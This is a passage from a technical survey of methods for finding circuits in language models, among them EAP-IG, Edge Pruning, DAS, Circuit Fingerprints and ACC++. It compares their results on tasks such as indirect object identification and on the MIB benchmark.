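The estimate assumes that the loss is linear in the edge's value, and it can be far off when it isn't. Suppose an edge carries a number x, which is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, and the loss is −min(x, 1). Patching the edge raises the loss from −1 to 0. But the loss is flat at x = 3, so the gradient is zero and EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

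EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts:

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σ ∇ᵥL(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), for k = 1 to m

Here e and e′ are the token embeddings of the original and altered prompts. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. If x moves in proportion to the blend, the five gradients in the example are taken at x = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The first is −1 and the others are 0, so their average is −0.2 and the score is −3 × −0.2 = 0.6. That is below the true effect of 1, but the method now detects the edge. With more steps, the score would approach 1.

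Averaging also lets researchers use KL divergence from the unpatched model's predictions as the loss. On the original prompt with nothing patched, this divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so ordinary EAP would give every edge a score of 0.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, including IOI, subject–verb agreement and matching capitals to countries. Both EAP's and EAP-IG's circuits shared most of their nodes with circuits found by causal interventions, but EAP-IG's were more faithful than EAP's on many tasks and no less faithful on the others. Circuits based on the exact effects of patching each edge were still sometimes more faithful than both.

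Large errors remain for some components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that gradient estimates understate the effect of head 4.11, a key head in the IOI circuit, by a factor of 4.4. It proposes a correction that accounts for how the gradient changes. When GPT-2 small completed dates, this correction recovered 83.2% of the five heads that exact patching ranked as most important, up from 70.1%.

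### Learning which edges to keep

Both ACDC and EAP select edges by their individual effects, although in ACDC an edge's effect depends on which edges have already been removed. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) instead adjusts all the edges together. It uses the formula from Hanna and colleagues' faithfulness test, Σ [ i·z + (1 − i)·z′ ], but lets each edge's i take any value between 0 and 1, so a component can receive a blend of the original and altered signals. Because these values can change gradually, gradient descent can train them while the model's weights stay fixed.

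The training loss combines the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's with a penalty for keeping too many edges. At the end of training, a threshold turns each edge's learned number into 0 or 1. Each component receives its own mixture of signals instead of reading from a shared residual stream, so the software has to store every earlier output, which takes more memory. A second set of numbers can switch off all of a component's outgoing edges at once. Small circuits were hard to reach in training without this second set.

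On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges. Bhaskar and colleagues used separate prompts for finding and testing circuits, so this advantage doesn't come from memorising the prompts. On the simpler single-template version, Edge Pruning did better mainly when the circuits were very small.

They also applied it to CodeLlama-13B, a programming model whose graph has 3.88 million edges, as it evaluated Boolean expressions. They found one circuit for prompts that gave instructions and another for prompts that gave worked examples. Each used about 0.04% of the edges and matched the full model's performance. The larger circuit contained 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, and each also worked well on the other type of prompt.

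### Backups and incomplete circuits

The greedy search that found gaps in the IOI circuit points to a general problem with judging components individually. Suppose two heads, a and b, each output 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, and the model's output is a + b − ab. This is a logical OR, because the model outputs 1 if either head does.

Patching either head individually in the original run doesn't change the output, so a search based on single effects misses both. EAP also misses them, because the gradient for a is 1 − b, which is 0. ACDC removes whichever head it tests first and then keeps the other. Edge Pruning's objective favours keeping only one, since one is enough to match the output and extra edges increase the penalty. EAP-IG does better because it averages gradients along the blend. If both heads' outputs rise steadily from 0 to 1, the average gradient for each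 approaches one half, and they get equal credit.

Patching in the other direction, by restoring one head in the altered run, finds both heads in this example because restoring either one returns the output to 1. But it fails if the output is ab, a logical AND, because restoring one head then has no effect. Removing heads from the original run works in that case. Using both directions finds the heads in both arrangements, but in larger groups, some effects can still appear only when several heads change together. A complete search would have to test every combination.

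*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) proposes holding some later components at their original values during patching so that they can't compensate. On IOI, the measured effect of patching was 0.14 for the Name Mover Heads as a group and 0.74 for the backups, which makes the backups look more important. Averaging over different choices of which components to hold fixed reversed the order, with 1.16 for the Name Mover Heads and 0.60 for the backups.

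JuntaLearner patches sets of heads together and learns which sets have the largest effects. It starts with large sets and gradually shrinks them, which worked better in three models than training on single heads throughout. Holding every eligible later component fixed worsened the resulting circuits in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. Across five tasks, JuntaLearner with one setting per model was slightly better on average than exact patching of each head, scoring 0.65 against 0.64 on a measure of how much removing the circuit damages task performance. The advantage was clearer in Llama.

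Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured how much removing a circuit harms other tasks, and several gradient-based rankings did poorly on this measure. For example, removing the heads that EAP-IG found in Qwen3-1.7B disrupted most of the target tasks as strongly as removing those found by the best methods. But on three of the five tasks, removing the EAP-IG heads did more damage to the other tasks on average, because many of the same heads ranked highly for every task. A large effect on the target task therefore doesn't show that a circuit is specific to that task.

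### Token positions

In Wang and colleagues' graph, each node is a head at one token position, so their circuit can include an S-Inhibition Head at "to" and leave out the same head everywhere else. Hanna and colleagues' graph has one node per head for the whole prompt, so a circuit in it shows which heads communicate but not at which positions.

Combining positions can also hide an edge. If patching an edge raises the loss by 2 at one position and lowers it by 2 at another, the two effects sum to 0, although the model depends on the edge at both. Giving each position its own nodes avoids this, but it makes the graph much larger and requires deciding which positions correspond across sentences. The seventh token may be a name in one sentence and a verb in the next. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged activations only across sentences built from the same template. Most natural text has no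 template, so finding a position-specific circuit in it requires another way to match words that have the same role in different sentences.

### Scoring circuits on a benchmark

Studies of circuits have used different tasks, ablations and definitions of faithfulness, so their results are hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to address this. One track scores circuits in the graph, and the other scores methods that locate a variable in an activation vector.

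The circuit track uses IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has easy and hard sets. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark also includes a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to perform IOI with a known circuit. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

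f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit gap between the right answer and the answer to the altered prompt, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1.

Each method must supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. Plotting f against circuit size gives a curve, and Mueller and colleagues calculate two scores from it:

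- the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), which is the area under the curve, with higher scores better;
- the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), which is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, with lower scores better.

If the circuits matched the model at every size, the CPR would be 1 and the CMD would be 0. With a random ranking of edges, the circuit typically recovers almost nothing until it includes half of them, and then f climbs to 1. The area under this curve, which is the CPR, is about 0.25, and the CMD is about 0.75.

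CPR can exceed 1, because a circuit can favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Leaving out the Negative Name Mover Heads, for example, would tend to widen the gap between "Mary" and "John". This would raise CPR but worsen CMD, because those heads are part of how the model normally performs the task. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that help with a task, and CMD for explaining the model's whole algorithm.

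The table below gives CMD scores for some of the methods they tested, using activations from altered prompts as the ablation.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | IOI, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama | Multiple choice, Llama | ARC easy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
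| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

EAP-IG had the best average scores on both CMD and CPR. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, possibly because Mueller and colleagues only had enough compute to run it on a few examples, and because it tests each edge separately. Circuits made of whole nodes did badly partly because the benchmark counts all of a node's outgoing edges toward the circuit's size.

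Information flow routes keep an edge if the sender's output vector is very similar to the receiver's input vector. The method needs the graph to determine which vectors to compare, but it uses no interventions or gradients. It usually did better than choosing edges at random, but on IOI in Llama it did worse. High similarity may show that one component wrote much of what another reads, but it doesn't show that this affects the model's answer.

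Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with a learned constant that harms the model's performance as little as possible. Its advocates prefer it because the constant doesn't depend on the prompt and does less incidental damage than an average. In the benchmark's results for EAP on IOI in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation had a CMD of 0.30, almost the same as the 0.29 for average activations and much worse than the 0.03 for altered prompts.

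That comparison favours altered prompts, because the benchmark also uses them to score the circuits. In the model with a known circuit, Mueller and colleagues instead measured how well each method ranked the circuit's edges above the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, altered prompts scored 0.73, optimal ablation 0.77 and averages 0.78. The differences are small and come from one model, but they suggest that altered prompts have a large advantage in the main results partly because they are used for both searching and scoring.

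### Later leaders, and a dispute over the score

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a public competition on the benchmark. One team raised CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43 by averaging the scores from three versions of EAP and a form of Edge Pruning. Another team kept only edges whose effects had the same sign across resampled sets of prompts, and improved how they selected edges from the scores. They reached CMD scores of 0.01 to 0.04 on IOI across the four models, but 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama, far worse than EAP's 0.09. Arad and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner.

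In 2026, several methods improved on the original results. In their work on neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues tested RelP, a method related to EAP that changes how gradients pass through a transformer's components. RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama and the second-best on the other two. *When Attribution Patching Lies* proposed a correction that beat EAP and EAP-IG on both CPR and CMD in five of six settings. The main exception was IOI in Gemma.

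*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) achieved a much larger improvement with a method that learns a score for each edge. At every training step, the method picks a circuit size at random, mostly keeps the highest-scoring edges up to that size, and adjusts the scores to increase the logit gap. One run therefore produces a ranking that works for circuits of every size. The paper reports first place on the public leaderboard, with an average of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up.

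A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favoured the right answer several times as strongly as the full model did. Arora, Acharya and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for having no upper limit, which lets a very high value at one size make up for poor values at others. They also object that it gives little weight to small circuits. Half of the size axis covers circuits with more than 50% of the edges, which are too large to explain much. Arora and colleagues propose measuring how often a circuit still prefers the right answer, with more weight on small circuits.

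Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared Matryoshka attribution with JuntaLearner, using circuits made of whole nodes. Their totals over 12 combinations of model and task imply an average CMD of about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution. Random edges did better than 0.92 in the original benchmark, at 0.68 to 0.75, although node and edge circuits aren't strictly comparable. But Matryoshka attribution recovered the behaviour with smaller circuits, and it did better on a faithfulness score that ignores any excess above 1 and gives small circuits more weight. It seems good at finding a few components that push the output strongly towards the right answer. CMD is the more relevant measure for someone who wants a circuit that behaves like the original model, and JuntaLearner did better on it.

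### Patching a layer's vector

A researcher can also intervene without choosing any components. The simplest way is to copy the residual stream at one layer and position from the altered run into the original run. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the information that distinguishes the prompts affects the answer. Patching every position in a layer at once would reveal nothing, because the stream at all positions is a complete cut, so the output would match that of the altered prompt.

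If the altered prompt changes the second "John" to "Sally", patching at that position should change the answer in early layers, based on the IOI circuit. The S-Inhibition Heads in layers 7 and 8 copy the signal to the final "to", so patching there should have the larger effect in later layers. These results would show where the signal is and roughly which layers move it, but not which of the 24 heads in those two layers move it, or how.

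Another limitation is that patching replaces everything in the vector. Mueller and colleagues test this with prompts about cities. A method should be able to change the country that a model associates with Paris, for example, without changing the continent or the language, but patching the whole vector changes all three.

### Patching part of a vector

Distributed alignment search (DAS) patches only part of the activation vector. The researcher first writes a hypothesis about the steps a network takes as a small causal model. For two-digit addition, this causal model might include a variable that is 1 when the units digits produce a carry and 0 otherwise. The researcher then looks for a subspace (a set of directions in the activation vector) that represents this variable.

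Take the prompts "17+25=" and "30+47=". The first sum has a carry and the second does not. If the network used the carry from the second prompt while solving the first, it should answer 32 instead of 42. DAS runs both prompts and replaces the vector h from the first with

h + P(h′ − h)

where h′ is the vector from the second prompt and P projects onto the chosen subspace. Only the part of h inside the subspace changes. The directions start at random, and training adjusts them until the network gives the answer that the causal model predicts as often as possible. In the earlier example of a stream rotated by 45 degrees, DAS could learn the diagonal direction that represents x₁, which neither coordinate represents by itself.

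The difference h′ − h is again a contrast vector, but the evidence comes from patching and checking the answer. The benchmark's second track scores DAS and other methods by how often the network gives the predicted answer. The alternatives to DAS in the table below learn which single dimensions of the vector to patch, or which features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is an auxiliary network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The table gives the scores for Llama as percentages, averaged over layers, with the best layer's score in brackets.

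| Variable | Whole vector | Single dimensions | SAE features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 77 (91) |
| Letter of the right answer | 77 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 94 (100) |
| Country of a city | 47 (53) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 58 (64) |
| Carry in addition | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) |

DAS did best for each of these variables, as expected from the only method that learns its directions from the causal model. SAE features did no better than single dimensions. Intervening on the whole vector worked perfectly for the answer's letter at the best layer but poorly for the answer's position, because the same vector represents both.

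Low scores are harder to interpret. In Gemma, DAS found the carry only 31% of the time on average, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance level. Gemma may not use a carry, or may represent it in a way that no linear subspace captures. Gemma also splits numbers into separate digits, whereas Llama treats a two-digit number as one token. DAS can test only the variables a researcher thinks of, at the positions the researcher chooses.

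High scores can also mislead. In the 2025 competition, a team added non-linear functions to DAS and raised the average score for the country variable in Llama from 58 to 70, but the score for the carry variable did not improve. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible non-linear method can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have, because the method itself can learn to compute it. They call for extra checks before treating such a variable as part of the model.

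Even when DAS finds the right subspace, it doesn't show which components wrote the information there or which ones read it. On IOI, Mueller and colleagues addressed this by applying DAS to the outputs of the four S-Inhibition Heads, which Wang and colleagues had already located by searching the graph. They looked for separate signals for the repeated name and for its position. When they could assign only whole heads to each signal, the best match was head 8.10 for the name and heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 for the position. Choosing directions inside the heads partly separated the two signals, reducing the mean squared error in predicting the logit gap from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name and from 2.45 to 2.20 for the position.

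## Experiments that find circuit components by comparing vectors

ACDC, EAP, Edge Pruning and DAS all patch activations or compute gradients of the model's output. Other researchers have tried to find circuits without doing either, from activation vectors recorded during ordinary forward passes. The most ambitious attempt is Circuit Fingerprints, by Saurez and colleagues.

### Circuit Fingerprints

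The method starts from a hypothesis by Saurez and colleagues that running "Paris" through a model on its own activates the same components that would produce "Paris" as an output. In its strict form, the hypothesis is that a component belongs to the circuit that produces "Paris" rather than "Rome" if and only if the component responds differently to those two tokens.

The strict form is hard to accept for IOI. If the whole input is "Mary", no name repeats, so the heads that detect repeated names have nothing to detect. The method partly avoids this because it uses the isolated answers mainly to choose a direction, and uses full prompts to find out how components behave.

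It begins with one forward pass on "Paris" and one on "Rome". The difference between the two final residual streams is the target direction, Δr. Two more passes, on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", give the change in each component's output, Δo. The component's score is

S = Δo · Δr / ‖Δr‖

which measures how far its output moved along the target direction. A component that changes a great deal at right angles to Δr scores 0. Because the stream is a sum, the scores of all the components add up to the total movement of the final stream along Δr.

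Saurez and colleagues calculate this product in each component's own space, before applying its output matrix W, because they think the matrix adds noise. This doesn't change the score, since (Wa) · b always equals a · (Wᵀb).

On one IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, the method and EAP-IG both gave their highest scores to heads at the last position in layers 9 to 11, the layers of the Name Mover Heads. An S-Inhibition Head mainly changes the queries of later heads, so a score for its direct contribution to the answer will tend to be too low. Saurez and colleagues therefore also score edges.

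Take the key of a later head j. Let Δk be a difference between two of its key vectors. Multiplying Δk by the head's key matrix W_K turns it into a direction in the residual stream, and the share of the signal that comes from an earlier component i is

R = (Δoᵢ · W_KΔk) / (Δrⱼ · W_KΔk)

where Δrⱼ is the change in the stream that enters head j. The shares sum to 1, again because the stream is a sum. They don't have to lie between 0 and 1, though. If two components contribute 3 and −2, the total is 1 and the shares are 3 and −2, and a total close to 0 would make the shares enormous. Saurez and colleagues describe Δk in one place as coming from the prompts and in another as coming from the isolated answers, so someone repeating the work would have to guess which they used.

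The same calculation for queries and values gives three shares per edge. To weight them, Saurez and colleagues run the head with all eight combinations of query, key and value from the original and altered prompts, and measure how far the head's output moves along the target direction each time. The query's weight is its Shapley value, which is the average effect of switching it from altered to original over every possible order of switching the three. In GPT-2 small, the Name Mover Heads depended mostly on their queries, as Wang and colleagues had found by path patching. The S-Inhibition Heads depended mostly on their keys, which is harder to reconcile with the earlier work because Wang and colleagues had traced those heads back through their values.

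An edge's score is the later head's importance multiplied by the weighted sum of the shares. The algorithm works backwards from the last layer, adding each edge's score to the importance of the earlier component. The algorithm as printed multiplies by the later component's importance twice, which may be a mistake.

The method can't work from whole-layer vectors alone, because it needs each component's separate output, the order of the components, and the weight matrices that connect them, all of which come from the computational graph. It also involves a small intervention, since running a head on a mixture of original and altered inputs is a patching experiment confined to that head. Saurez and colleagues claim to need no causal intervention, but this is true only in the sense that they never patch a head and then run the rest of the model.

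### How the score differs from EAP's

Again, z and z′ are a component's outputs on the original and altered prompts. EAP's score is (z′ − z) · ∇L, and the Circuit Fingerprints score is (z − z′) · Δr/‖Δr‖. Apart from the sign of the activation difference, the scores differ only in the second vector.

For an edge that goes straight to the output, the two can even agree. The model computes each logit as the inner product of the final stream and an output vector w for that token. If the loss is the negative logit gap, and we ignore the final normalisation, the gradient is −(w_Paris − w_Rome) and the EAP score becomes

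(z − z′) · (w_Paris − w_Rome)

So the two methods rank these edges identically if Δr is parallel to w_Paris − w_Rome.

Nothing guarantees that it is, because the model uses the final vector at "Paris" to predict the word after "Paris", not "Paris" itself. But GPT-2 small uses the same vectors to look up input tokens and to score output tokens, and the starting vector stays in the running sum, so part of w_Paris − w_Rome may well still be present at the last layer. That might explain some of the method's success, and it would be less surprising than the explanation Saurez and colleagues give.

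A wrong direction can change the ranking of components. Suppose the logit gap is h₁, the first of the two numbers in the stream. Between the two prompts, component A's output changes by (2, 1) and component B's by (0, 3). The correct direction, (1, 0), gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0. If the isolated answers gave the direction (0.6, 0.8), A would still score 2, but B would score 2.4 and rank above A even though it doesn't affect the gap.

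Gradients have a different weakness, which is that they can be zero even when an edge affects the loss. EAP missed the edge whose value x fell from 3 to 0 because the loss, −min(x, 1), has zero gradient at x = 3. Circuit Fingerprints uses a fixed direction instead of a gradient, so it would detect such an edge. But it would measure the edge's effect as the whole change of 3, although the true effect on the loss is 1.

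### How well the circuits work

Saurez and colleagues scored their circuits with the benchmark's CMD and CPR, which require ablating everything outside the circuit. Their evidence that the search works therefore depends on interventions on the full model, even though the search itself may not need them. The table gives their CMD scores for IOI, subject–verb agreement and multiple-choice questions. Lower scores are better. They left out multiple choice for GPT-2 small because that model has no circuit for the task.

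| Model | Task | EAP | EAP-IG | Circuit Fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| GPT-2 small | Agreement | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | IOI | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Agreement | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | IOI | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Agreement | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
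| Llama 3.2 1B | Multiple choice | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| OPT 1.3B | IOI | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| OPT 1.3B | Agreement | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| OPT 1.3B | Multiple choice | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Circuit Fingerprints did worse than EAP-IG in all 11 cases. It beat EAP once, tied with it three times and did worse seven times. But the gaps were small. Mueller and colleagues found that a random ranking of edges scores about 0.75 on IOI in GPT-2 small, so a score of 0.06 means the method found most of what the gradient methods find there. Saurez and colleagues say they wanted to show that the geometry contains the circuit, not to beat the best search.

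The CPR scores add little, because in most cases they are 1 minus the CMD, and some are wrong. Some of the multiple-choice entries are percentages, such as 94.0 instead of 0.94. For IOI in OPT, EAP-IG has a CMD of 0.00 and a CPR of 1.50. These can't both be right, because a CPR of 1.50 means that the faithfulness curve is on average 0.5 above the line f = 1, so the CMD, which is the area between them, must be at least 0.5. These errors don't change the ranking by CMD, but they make me hesitate to rely on differences of 0.01 in the table.

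The method also uses only the final token position, "to", and ignores layer normalisation. Several classes of head in the IOI circuit act at earlier positions, so a search limited to the final token cannot trace the signal back to its source. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes how EAP instead sums its scores over all positions. The circuits from Circuit Fingerprints may still score well if an edge that ranks highly at "to" stays in the circuit at every position.

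### Steering with the same directions

If the answer directions reflect how the model computes, adding them to its activations should change what it does. Saurez and colleagues tested this on 100 IOI prompts by replacing the direction for the right name with the direction for the wrong one in the heads their method had found. The probability of the right name fell to 0.014, and the wrong name's logit exceeded the right name's by 4.07. Patching in activations from the altered prompt gave a probability of 0.0 and a gap of 7.34. The directions therefore affect the answer, though less than patching does. To show that the method also chose the right heads, the experiment would need to apply the same directions to other heads and find a weaker effect.

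In a second test, Saurez and colleagues extracted directions for emotions from instructions such as "Answer with joy", and applied them to 25 heads in Llama 3.2 1B while the model answered neutral prompts. A separate classifier recognised the intended emotion 69.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% when the model only received the instruction.

The results behind that average varied widely by emotion. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 87.8% for joy, from 53.1% to 89.8% for sadness and from 32.7% to 79.6% for surprise, but it fell from 75.5% to 67.3% for disgust and from 55.1% to 24.5% for anger. Steering also introduced factual errors. Under sadness and disgust, factual accuracy was 81% and 78%, and the inventor Alexander Graham Bell became "Alexander Bonniweeper". Saurez and colleagues chose the number of heads by how well it performed, so even the average may be slightly too high. They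 say the experiment confirms that one set of directions both identifies a circuit and controls it, but for anger, at least, either the direction or the choice of heads must have been wrong.

### Closeness to the sum

An older method needs neither an answer direction nor a second prompt. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, treat the residual stream at each layer and position as a node. The edges into a node are the vectors that add up to it: the stream from the layer below, the MLP block's output, and each head's output divided up by the token it came from. If the vectors z₁, z₂ and so on add up to y, the closeness of z to the sum is

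max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing by the total closeness of all the contributions gives each edge's importance. The search starts at the final vector, keeps the edges above a threshold, and repeats the process at every node it reaches.

Suppose two components contribute (1, 0) and (0, 9) to a sum of (1, 9). Their closeness values are 1 and 9, so their importances are 0.1 and 0.9. But if the output depends only on the first number in the sum, that number comes entirely from the component with an importance of 0.1.

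On IOI in GPT-2 small, the routes consisted largely of heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit, but they also included several other heads on nearly every prompt. These extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted how often each head appeared on prompts with three different names. The remaining heads were closer to a circuit for IOI, so a second set of prompts was still useful.

The choice of that second set matters as much here as in patching. For prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", earlier researchers had used start years ending in 01 as the contrast. Ferrando and Voita found nearly the same important heads with 01 as with other years. This makes sense because a model completing a range that starts in 1701 still has to avoid 00. With start years ending in 00, the heads that handle "greater than" became less important. They present this as evidence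 that patching is fragile, but their own subtraction also gave different results for the two contrasts.

Because the method doesn't need a contrasting prompt, it works on ordinary text. Ferrando and Voita ran 1,000 sentences through Llama 2 7B and found that the attention heads and MLP blocks in most layers usually added almost nothing to the vector at the first full stop. For later tokens, this vector played much the same role as the special token at the beginning of a text. A patching study that used pairs of prompts would be unlikely to find this.

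The evidence for the IOI routes was their overlap with published heads, but overlap was a poor indicator of faithfulness. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, the routes were far less faithful on IOI than EAP's circuits. A method can find many of the right heads and still rank the connections between them badly.

*Attention as a Routing Graph* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) uses an even simpler score and does test it by ablation. The score is the attention weight from one token to another multiplied by the length of the value vector at the attended token. The search starts at the last position, keeps the 15 highest-scoring edges, moves to the tokens those edges came from, and repeats for four steps. Removing the edges it found on IOI in GPT-2 small lowered the logit gap by 5.30 on average, compared with 0.13 for the same number of random edges. The search usually found the first heads in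 the circuit for continuing a repeated sequence, but only sometimes found the later ones.

The comparison with random edges is weaker evidence than it appears, because most attention weights are small and random edges therefore carry much less attention than edges chosen for their high scores. Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge that part of the difference comes from removing more attention, but they did not measure how much. The score also does not depend on the answer, except that the search starts at the position where the model gives it.

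### Codes that occur only when the task has an answer

*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024) compares two sets of prompts without subtracting their vectors. The positive examples are ordinary task prompts, and the negative examples are similar prompts with no correct answer, such as an IOI prompt in which a third person gives the object away. O'Neill and Bui record the output of every head in GPT-2 small, average it over positions, and train one small SAE on 10 examples. For each head and prompt, they keep only the index of the SAE's most active feature, which they call a code.

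A head scores highly if many of its codes occur only on positive examples:

u = (codes only on positive examples) / (codes on either kind)

If a head produces codes 4, 9 and 17 on positive examples and codes 9 and 30 on negative ones, two of its four distinct codes appear only on the positive examples, so u is 0.5. Rescaling these scores across heads and applying a threshold gives the circuit.

O'Neill and Bui compared the result with published circuits for IOI, "greater than", and completing the documentation of Python functions. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a head from the known circuit outranks a head from outside it. When choosing heads, their method matched or beat ACDC and two other searches on all three tasks. ACDC did better on the Python task when their method used pairs of codes. Their method also found the Negative Name Mover Heads,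 which other automated searches had often missed.

O'Neill and Bui then replaced the outputs of all heads outside their IOI circuit with outputs from altered prompts. The 40 heads in the circuit produced a logit gap of 3.62, against 3.55 for the full model. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads gave 4.11 in the same test. O'Neill and Bui's circuit is therefore closer to the model it is supposed to describe, though they call it slightly worse because its gap is smaller. Forty other heads gave −2.23, which confirms that the method had found heads the task depends on.

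They set the size of the circuit by picking the threshold that gave the best match to the published circuit, but a new task would have no published circuit to compare against. Nearly the same threshold was best for both IOI and "greater than", which suggests that one value might work more widely.

Of all these methods, choosing heads by their codes uses the graph least. It requires only the boundaries between heads, but it doesn't show how the heads communicate. One version by O'Neill and Bui looks for pairs of codes that occur together only on positive examples, but two heads that both respond to a repeated name would produce such pairs even if neither used the other's output. The method also averages over positions, which removes information about where in the sentence each head acts, and it leaves out MLP blocks.

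### Tracing why a head attends

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) starts from the narrower question of why a head attends to one token and not another. Its method, ACC++, improves on an earlier one called attention-causal communication (ACC) and traces a circuit for a single prompt from one forward pass.

Before a head converts its scores into attention weights, its score for a pair of tokens is

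xᵀΩy

where x and y are the residual streams at the receiving token and the attended token, and Ω combines the head's query and key matrices. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, splits Ω into pairs of directions. The head multiplies how far x extends along one direction by how far y extends along its partner, scales the product, and adds the results for all the pairs. ACC++ calls one earlier component's contribution along one of these directions a candidate signal.

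A candidate matters only if it raises one token's score relative to the others. Suppose a head scores two tokens 3 and 1, which gives them attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Removing a signal that added 2 to both scores doesn't change the weights, because the new scores, 1 and −1, still differ by 2. But if the signal added 2 only to the first score, removing it leaves both scores at 1, and the weights become equal. ACC++ estimates this effect for every candidate by averaging gradients as all the scores grow from 0 to their actual values. It then removes candidates in order of importance until the attention weight falls below a threshold. On IOI, the threshold is 2.5 times the weight the token would get if the head attended evenly to all tokens, or about 0.17 with 15 tokens.

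The removed candidates become edges. ACC++ starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit, explains the attention of each head among them, and then moves on to the heads that supplied the signals. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the resulting graphs had on average 85 nodes and 154 edges, compared with 205 nodes and 639 edges for ACC.

ACC++ works from one prompt without rerunning the model, but it makes limited use of gradients and interventions. It calculates what one head's attention would have been without certain signals. Like Circuit Fingerprints, it uses the computational graph to split the residual stream into component outputs and the weights to choose which directions matter.

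Franco and colleagues compared the traced circuits with published ones and with those from ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning, and found substantial overlap. They also removed or strengthened signals while the model was running. Doing this to the signals that ACC++ had selected changed performance on IOI considerably, while doing it to random signals had much weaker effects. The edited residual streams had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the originals, so the changes in performance didn't come from pushing the model into a very unusual state. The interventions confirm that many of the signals matter to the answer, but they don't establish that a whole traced circuit would reproduce the model's behaviour with everything else ablated.

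The method explains where a head attends but not how the information the head copies reached that position. If an MLP block supplied a signal, the trace stops at that block. The threshold comes from a rule of thumb about the usual spread of attention weights, and raising the threshold makes the graph smaller.

### Different circuits for different prompts

Because ACC++ produces a circuit for each prompt, Franco and colleagues could test whether all IOI prompts use the same one. They varied the order of the names and used 15 wordings. In ABBA prompts, the correct name comes first, as in "Mary and John … John gave". In BABA prompts, it comes second, as in "John and Mary … John gave". They treated each circuit as a set of edges labelled with directions, and measured the distance between two circuits as the proportion of their combined edges that appear in only one of them.

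In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear families, one for each name order, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed a larger number of small families based on the wording.

In GPT-2 small, the two families differed more in the signals between heads than in which heads took part. Name Mover Head 9.9 appeared in the typical circuits of both, but the signals that set its query at "to" pointed in partly opposite directions, with a negative cosine similarity. In a BABA prompt about Jack and Kelly, four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that an automatic labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". S-Inhibition Head 8.6 wrote a matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 then attended to "Kelly". In ABBA prompts the right name isn't the second item, and the model relied on more general signals about repeated structure.

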